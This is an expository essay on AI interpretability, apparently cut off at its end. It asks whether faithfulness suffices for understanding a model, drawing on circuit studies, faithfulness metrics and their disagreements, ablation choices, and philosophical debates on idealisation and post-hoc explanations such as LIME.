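# What an interpretability method needs besides faithfulness to give understanding of a model

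## What it means to explain and to understand a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why models behave as they do. Most current models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. No programmer writes the rules that the trained model follows, and a person cannot find them by reading the weights. Researchers therefore construct explanations of what a model did, which may be scores, diagrams, simplified models or plain sentences.

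People often expect an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly represents what the model relied on. But they usually want an explanation in order to understand the model, whether to monitor it, repair it or decide how far to trust it. Faithfulness is different from understanding, and how the two relate depends on how each is defined and on the kind of explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

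Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a picture, the result is often a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image. For a text, it is a set of highlighted words. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) mentions a classifier for telling dogs from wolves that relied on snow in the background. A good saliency map for such a classifier would mark the snow and leave the animal mostly blank, giving a developer reason to reject the model.

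Attribution to the input doesn't show what happens between input and output. Researchers try to explain this with circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who identify it, carries out one behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), which many later studies have reused. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. John is the subject and appears twice.

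They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, before scores are converted into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on IOI. The two figures need not conflict, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word first.

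A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another, implement roughly this procedure. "Duplicate token" heads detect that John has already occurred. "S-inhibition" heads use that signal to steer the "name mover" heads away from John, and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Four other groups assist these heads, stand in for them or partly counteract them. To see what this circuit of 26 heads could do alone, the researchers ablated the other heads by replacing each head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated only attention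 heads, so their account explains little about the rest of the network.

The network's designers built in the heads, and the concepts a model uses may not correspond to them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for other units. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input through an internal code. The sparse version is trained with a penalty on codes that have many active units. When researchers apply it to a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text, they get a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A person or another model then names a feature after inspecting the inputs on which it is most active.

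Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature they named "Texas" was active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a model's computation rather than only reconstructing its activity. Naming the features is the weak step. As Šekrst and Geld point out, training a sparse autoencoder does not require its features to be readable, and a name that predicts well when a feature is active may still describe something that only correlates with the feature's role.

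Explanations in words need no separate naming step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapted one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a short English description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They trained the pair until the rebuilt activation resembled the original. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house".

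The same description also contained errors. It attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which did not contain it (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even readable. Bazzani and Mossing have since reduced the number of false claims (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a related method, in which a user asks a second model questions in ordinary English and that model receives the first model's activations along with each question.

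### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate component trained to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce reasonable-sounding ones, but this training doesn't ensure that they describe how the model being explained worked.

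Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no cue to doubt it, while an implausible one would at least lead the judge to ask questions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only report whether it looks right. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task,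 even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. The system would be useful for judging when to trust the output, but it would misinform a user who wanted to know why the model gave an answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that faithfulness is all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will diverge from what the model does, and a critic can nearly always find such an input. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, and the measurements do not always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argues that faithfulness is insufficient to define what people want from an explanation.

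### Understanding as a set of abilities

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, while understanding also involves the person or agent who has the explanation. Páez (2020) complains in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the field set out to make models understandable without first asking what it means to understand one, which left its methods without a well-defined goal. What counts as understanding may also vary with the audience. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model will not have a computer scientist's background, and nobody expects them to acquire it.

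The philosopher of science Henk de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, treats understanding as a skill, whereas philosophers have often treated it as a kind of knowledge or an inner state of grasping something. On his view, to understand a phenomenon is to be able to use a theory to predict how it will behave, and the most important requirement is that the theory be intelligible to the people who use it. His later book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. The three-step procedure for IOI passes this test because anyone who knows it can see, without calculating, that exchanging the two names throughout the sentence should exchange the answer.

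De Regt holds that scientific understanding of a phenomenon requires an explanation that is intelligible, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. The reviewer objects that this is too lenient, because a just-so story, made up after the fact to fit what everyone already knows, could meet all these conditions. The objection also applies to AI models, because it is easy to look at a few outputs and invent a tidy reason for them. De Regt's emphasis on prediction partly answers the objection, since a story fitted to old cases will often fail on new ones, but this helps only if somebody tests the story on new cases.

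In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues (2024) propose measuring an agent's understanding by the questions it can answer. They don't rely on the feeling of understanding, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. What-questions ask for facts, why-questions ask for explanations, and what-if questions ask how things would change under other conditions. For example, a student might be asked what happens to the period of a weight on a spring if the spring is stiffer, or if it breaks. What-if questions are the most demanding, because the student needs a good explanation and must also know when it applies. In their view, someone who can answer only the easier questions still has some understanding, but it is less developed. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*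 (2025) extends the what-if test from natural phenomena to technology, and argues that different types of technological understanding call for different sets of what-if questions.

Understanding an AI model plausibly consists of at least four abilities. A person who understands the model can predict its output on new inputs, answer what-if questions about changes to the input or to the model's parts, change its behaviour in a chosen way by intervening on it, and recognise where their explanation of the model stops holding.

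Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that draws on several of these at once. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

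The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but the three-step procedure, taken literally, discards both names here and leaves no answer, while the model still preferred Mary about three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their original analysis had not covered. They conceded that a person could have come up with these sentences without knowing the circuit. Their account thus helped them predict some of the model's behavior and see fairly clearly what they could not predict.

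### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Scientists also use models to understand other things, which has different requirements. Sullivan illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two types of actor occupy a grid, and any actor with fewer than 30% of its own type among its neighbours moves to the nearest free space. After several rounds, the grid is segregated. A person can understand this simulation completely and still not know why any real city is segregated, because that requires evidence that such preferences drive where people live. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

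She argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is link uncertainty, not the network's opacity. An opaque network that classifies skin lesions can help doctors understand which moles call for a biopsy, because medicine already has extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma. An equally opaque network that predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs gave no comparable insight into the origins of sexual orientation, because many of the features it tracked came from how people groom themselves and pose for profile pictures.

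We still need to explain the network when the network itself is what we want to understand. Sullivan grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works. Her notion of a link is useful here too, because a circuit diagram or a set of named features is itself a simplified model of the network. Even someone who understands the diagram perfectly has learned about the network only to the extent that evidence connects the two.

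We still need to ask whether faithfulness is necessary or sufficient for understanding a model. Someone might learn to predict and control a model from an explanation that misdescribes what the model relied on, much as scientists learn from idealised theories that are strictly false. An explanation might also be correct about everything the model relied on and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model will do next.

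## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

Answering either question requires a way to measure how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have no independent record of what a trained model relied on, so they test explanations indirectly. They delete part of the input or disable part of the network, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. This test has many versions, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

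### Measures for input attributions

Three well-known measures start from an input x and a score s(x), usually the probability the model gives to its predicted class.

Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It tests the numbers in an attribution. Write φ for the list of attribution scores, one per feature, and I for a change to the input. In the simplest case, each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and I has a 1 for every feature that the tester deletes. The attribution scores of the deleted features should then add up to the fall in the model's score:

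infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

The term φ · I is the predicted fall, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. The result is an average squared error, so zero is perfect. The tester must choose which changes to average over.

*ERASER* (DeYoung et al., 2019) proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness alongside seven text datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each answer. Both measures take a set of selected features, R, without individual scores. A tester can also apply them to an attribution by letting R be its highest-scoring features.

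sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A good result is a low sufficiency value, which means that R alone nearly reproduces the original score, and a high comprehensiveness value, which means that the score drops sharply without R.

Suppose an input has three features, a, b and c. The model's score is 1.00 with all three, 0.90 with a alone, 0.30 with b alone, 0.95 with b and c, and 0.90 with a and c. The important feature is a according to one explanation and b according to another.

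| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| {b} | 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10 |

{a} scores better on sufficiency and {b} scores better on comprehensiveness, so the two measures disagree about which explanation is more faithful, even though both are calculated correctly. Feature a alone nearly reproduces the model's output, but removing it changes the output little because b and c together do nearly as well.

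Infidelity can support either ranking here, depending on what the tester deletes. If the tester deletes a and b one at a time, the score falls by 0.05 and 0.10, so an attribution with zero error must rate b above a. If the tester deletes c along with each of them, the score falls by 0.70 and 0.10, so an attribution with zero error must rate a above b by 0.60. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of change to the input. A method can therefore have the lowest infidelity because the tester happened to choose its kind of change.

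Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that all three measures can conflict at once. They construct a model score over four features, along with three attributions of the same output, and use the two top-scoring features of each attribution as R.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
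|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one measure. The model in the proof is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

The measures also disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranking highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

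A sentence with half its words deleted is also out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike most of the text in the model's training data. The model may respond to this strangeness as well as to the lost information, so a large fall in the score is ambiguous evidence that the model relied on the deleted words.

### Three choices behind each measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because faithfulness is underspecified. A reader could take a set of highlighted words, for example, as a claim that the words were enough for the prediction or as a claim that the model needed them.

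To calculate a faithfulness score, a researcher has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in these terms. In one of them, a measure for image heat maps called AOPC, a larger fall in the model's score counts as better, as it does in comprehensiveness, but AOPC averages the falls over a series of images in which random pixels replace more and more of the top-ranked regions. Another, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features with baseline values and calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual falls. Doubling every number in an attribution doesn't change this correlation, but it usually changes the infidelity.

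Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that the measures are noisy readings of a single quantity and that researchers should therefore look for the least noisy one. Their rewritten versions reproduce each measure's rankings exactly but still define different quantities. The three-feature example supports them because it contains no noise.

Shanklin and colleagues also hold that the measures share one standard of accuracy, the model's behaviour. This is less convincing as a finding, because their framework only admits measures that use the model's output scores. It excludes the kind of measure wanted by someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. They do limit their conclusion to attributions and selected sets of features.

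*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible if nobody has decided what the explanation is for, but users still won't know which result to act on. Shanklin and colleagues would decide this based on how the explanation will be used, and they try this approach on credit-denial notices.

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons", and the rule's official interpretation requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their method starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches one factor at a time to the denied applicant's value, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk. It averages these amounts over every possible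 order of switching and selects the factors with the largest averages as the reasons.

The comparisons depend on which approved profile is used. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of qualifying. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

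Factors that interact are harder to handle. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, while either alone adds nothing. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever interacting factor comes later in the order gets the whole 4, so each averages 2, and a notice with two reasons will list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

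Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice favours some profiles over others but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. Deciding what an explanation is for can therefore rule out some measures and still leave more than one.

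### The circuit score

With circuits, researchers alter the network and leave the input alone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use a normalised score:

circuit score = ( m(C) − m(empty) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) )

Here m is performance on the task, usually the average logit difference. The researcher measures it for the intact model, for the circuit C with everything outside it ablated, and for the empty circuit, in which every part is ablated. The score is the gap in performance between C and the empty circuit, divided by the gap between the model and the empty circuit. If the model's logit difference is 4.0, C's is 3.4 and the empty circuit's is 1.0, the score is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 80%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit was a simpler ratio that did not subtract the empty circuit's performance.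 In this example, that ratio would be 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%.

The score can exceed 1 because some attention heads push the model away from the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the model. Whether that should count in the circuit's favour depends on what the researcher wants to know. Mueller and colleagues note that people have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding every part that affects it. They therefore calculate the score at ten circuit sizes and report the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for circuits that perform better. They also report the area between the curve and 1, which grows whether a circuit does worse or better than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends this second measure for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

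*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second summary penalises methods for correctly finding parts of the model that hurt its performance. Such methods include these parts in small circuits because their effects are large, and the circuits then perform badly.

On single inputs, the denominator can be small enough to distort the score. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to one multiple-choice question at a time. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the baseline was the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question. On one marketing question, performance was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the baseline and 0.10 for the circuit. The gap between model and baseline was so small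 that the circuit's faithfulness score came to 2.15. On another question, the faithfulness score was −1.57.

Wu and Barez propose dividing the circuit's distance from the model by the size of the gap, capping the result at 1 and subtracting it from 1. The new score always lies between 0 and 1, and both of these circuits get 0. But a circuit can still score fairly high when the corrupted version is not a useful baseline. On a third question, the model did better on the corrupted version (0.39) than on the original (0.17), yet the circuit scores 0.68. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as invalid and reports no number, which seems safer.

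### How ablation changes what the circuit does

Each part of a language model takes as input a running total of the outputs of earlier parts. In the IOI circuit, for example, the total that reaches the name mover heads at the end combines the signal from the S-inhibition heads with the output of every other earlier part. Ablating the parts outside the circuit changes this total. The name movers' weights stay the same, but their inputs may be unlike any they receive in normal operation.

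Researchers disagree about what should replace an ablated part's activity. Zero is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Zeros and random noise can both push the network well outside its usual range of activity. Replacing the activity with its average over many inputs, or with its value on one other input (called resampling), keeps the network closer to its usual state. Another option is to learn the best constant for each part, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that IOI circuits with such constants still often fail to reproduce the model's errors.

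Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already shown how much the choice of ablation affects faithfulness scores by repeating the test of the IOI circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating connections between heads gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position in the text gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified in the circuit's description. Some combinations produced scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections ablated at the specified positions, had a median score well above 100%.

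The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they took a percentage for each sentence and then averaged. The percentages for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit therefore matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues ask researchers to report the worst cases as well as the average.

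They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. Averages and resampled values remove only what differs between the inputs, leaving what they share, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Zeros remove that too. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zeros, and one who only wants to know how the model picks between names should use averages.

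A more exact example is a tiny network compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and found that three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues treated the resampling circuit as the correct answer, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

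The choice of ablation can also reverse a comparison between methods. Seth and colleagues ran six circuit-finding methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. When they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from a corrupted sentence, EAP-GP's circuit scored 1.000 and IBCircuit's scored 0.490. Under zero ablation, which sets the outside activity to zero, EAP-GP's circuit scored 0.217 and IBCircuit's scored 0.709.

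### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

If the choice of ablation moved all faithfulness scores up or down together, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores can be used this way in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the intact model's. They measured its behaviour on a separate set of prompts, usually as the share of its answers that matched the model's. They call a pair of circuits misranked when the circuit with the worse behaviour gets the better faithfulness score. They compared only circuits of the same size, so a pair could not be misranked because one circuit kept more of the network.

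In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks, rather than searching for circuits, and swapped some of the parts for others from outside the circuit. In one task, Greater-Than, the model must complete a span of years with a later year than the first. Resampling misranked 4.4% of the Greater-Than pairs. Zero ablation misranked 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, and the circuits it wrongly favoured were on average 25.5 percentage points worse in behaviour. Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. In comparisons of the published IOI circuit with its altered versions, it misranked only 3.9% of the pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

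They then compared the circuits that four automatic search methods returned for the same tasks. Under resampling, between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs were misranked, depending on the method. Two other ways to calculate the faithfulness score gave similar overall rates.

Many of the reversals behind these percentages involve circuits that were almost equally good. For each search method, the average loss among misranked pairs under resampling was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. On a task such as IOI, with 100 test prompts and three resampled values for each, a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. The losses were larger under zero ablation, at 11.75 points for one of the methods.

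Geng and colleagues' standard of good behaviour also depends on an ablation, because they measure behaviour with the rest of the network ablated by resampling. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% shows first of all that zero ablation and resampling disagree about Greater-Than circuits, and a defender of zero ablation could argue that resampling is at fault. Geng and colleagues have some evidence for their standard. In ten small networks with known mechanisms, the true circuit agreed with the model on at least 97% of answers, and agreement generally fell as they replaced more of the circuit. But the published circuit for one of the four language-model tasks, completing Python documentation, agreed with its model on only 34% of answers. Either that circuit is badly incomplete or the standard does not suit it.

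This objection doesn't apply to the reversals under resampling, because both measurements use the same kind of ablation. But those reversals could arise because a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may not flip it. This would cause some misranking even if ablation did no harm.

To test whether ablation caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that were still misranked on new prompts and had a behavioural gap of at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

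This is good evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to misranking, but the figure of 96 needs some care because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, and a search that long might also overturn some correct rankings. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better faithfulness score. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produced them. Isolating a circuit without changing what its parts receive is still an open problem.

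## Whether an explanation must be faithful

Every measure of faithfulness involves disputed choices, so it matters how much faithfulness an explanation needs. The usual reason for requiring it is that people act on explanations. A clinician might read one to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. A developer who trusts a false account of a fault may repair a part that was working.

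### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful. In this kind of explanation, researchers leave the original model as it is and build a second, simpler model to imitate it. If the imitation always matched the original, nobody would need the original, so as long as people do need it, the imitation must differ from it on some inputs. If the two disagree on 10% of inputs and a user can't tell which ones, the user has little reason to trust the imitation on any input.

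Rudin would not be satisfied even if an explanation's predictions closely matched the model's. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model can use race to reproduce the predictions of a program that does not use it. COMPAS also seems to be nonlinear. If so, a linear model cannot copy it exactly, and the linear model's race term may absorb part of the error. A developer who trusted the linear model would look for a race input to remove from COMPAS and might find none, while any unfairness that came in through criminal history would remain.

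*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also reaches them by the same steps. Rudin would call explanations that meet only the first standard "summaries of predictions". For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models simple enough to read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs testing. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

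Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be entirely true and still leave out too much to replace the model. For example, Rudin points out in the same paper that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who learns this knows something exact about the program but still cannot calculate anybody's score.

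In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call faithfulness necessary "in most cases". They allow an explanation to be faithful either to the model or to the specific behavioural property it describes. A summary of how COMPAS scores vary with race could meet the second standard, provided it made no claims about how COMPAS calculates them.

Their exception is a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps, which look sensible only when the model is right, would serve this user well. In some experiments, faithfulness scores have also not tracked how useful explanations are. But the exception shows only that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, not that it can give understanding.

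### Explaining with false assumptions

Science poses a harder problem for the view that an explanation must be faithful, because scientists seem to understand a great deal through theories they know to be false. The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. A common derivation assumes that the molecules do not interact, although all real molecules do. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation.

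Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that idealisations can help people understand because of their inaccuracy, since a fully accurate description may bury the pattern that matters. For gases, a more accurate equation is available:

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for interactions among three, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. If B/V is −0.005 for some gas in a large container, the ideal gas law overstates the pressure by about half a percent. If the gas is compressed to a twentieth of that volume at the same temperature, the term becomes −0.1, and the law overstates the pressure by about 11%, even without counting the later terms.

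Elgin thinks that including the extra terms for the large container is misleading as well as wasted effort, because it suggests that they matter. But she doesn't approve of every convenient falsehood. In *True Enough* (2017), she requires theories to stay tethered to the phenomena, though she denies that truth is the only acceptable tether. She also holds that an inaccuracy can help with one question and mislead on another. An economist studying total car sales can treat buyers as perfectly rational, because their individual quirks cancel out. The same assumption would mislead a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars, because it leaves out what the psychologist is studying.

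Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to defend post-hoc explanations. His main example is LIME, a method for explaining single decisions. To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary or amount of debt, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

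Critics say that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, the explanation model computes something different from the original model and matches the original's outputs imperfectly. The critics conclude that post-hoc explanations don't give significant understanding, because an explanation with both faults probably can't. Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because the ideal gas law has them too and still helps us understand gases.

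Fleisher also argues that LIME's distortions serve the same purposes as scientific idealisations. A linear model is simple enough for people to follow. Setting a feature's weight to zero marks it as unimportant, just as the ideal gas law marks the forces between molecules as unimportant by leaving them out. LIME's focus on small changes picks out the ones an applicant could plausibly make. Since a made-up explanation can also be simple, he counts these qualities as evidence only when the explanation model is also successful in other ways, such as making useful predictions. He concedes that current methods may often fall short. LIME and another method, SHAP, can rank different features as the most important for the same decision.

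### Whether the falsehood does the work

In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) had already argued that the false part of an idealisation contributes only convenience. The accurate gas equation also shows that interactions become negligible when the volume is large. Assuming that there are no interactions gives the same result with less work, but the result is right only because it matches the accurate calculation. If the correction terms had stayed large, the same assumption would have wrongly implied that the interactions were irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa therefore credit the understanding to the parts of the theory that are approximately true.

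In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik agrees with Elgin. She argues that understanding is partly a state of mind, so when a false assumption lets people see a pattern that a more accurate equation would obscure, its falsity contributes to their understanding. She points out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law even where they could use something more accurate.

This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because Potochnik also says that both sides require some accuracy. She thinks the ideal gas law should be approximately true of the gas, but the assumption that particles don't interact need not be. By the same reasoning, LIME may treat a neural network as if it were linear if what it reports about the decision is roughly right, though we can't establish that by analogy with physics.

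Sullivan (2024) presses this point in *SIDEs*, arguing that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at a respectable kind of idealisation, not that it succeeds. One check she proposes is whether the explanation model gives the same output as the original on every input. In a study she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. Another check, which she calls elimination, is whether the original decision stays the same after removing any subset of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests this. The sufficiency measure from *ERASER* comes fairly close, but it only tests removing all of those features at once. She doubts that LIME and SHAP would pass reliably, because researchers have produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature.

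*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that such explanations can give some "objectual" understanding of a model, meaning a grasp of the model as a subject, but not explanatory understanding. It therefore allows them a more limited role than Fleisher does, who was defending explanatory understanding, such as understanding why the model refused one's loan.

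### One approximation and two questions

The same approximation can be harmless or misleading. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 20 if the applicant's debts exceed $30,000, and approves the loan if the result is at least 20. An applicant with an income of $38,000 and debts of $60,000 scores 18, so the model rejects the application.

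Now suppose that somebody fits a linear approximation using only small changes, of up to $5,000 in income or debt. The result is

score = income − 20

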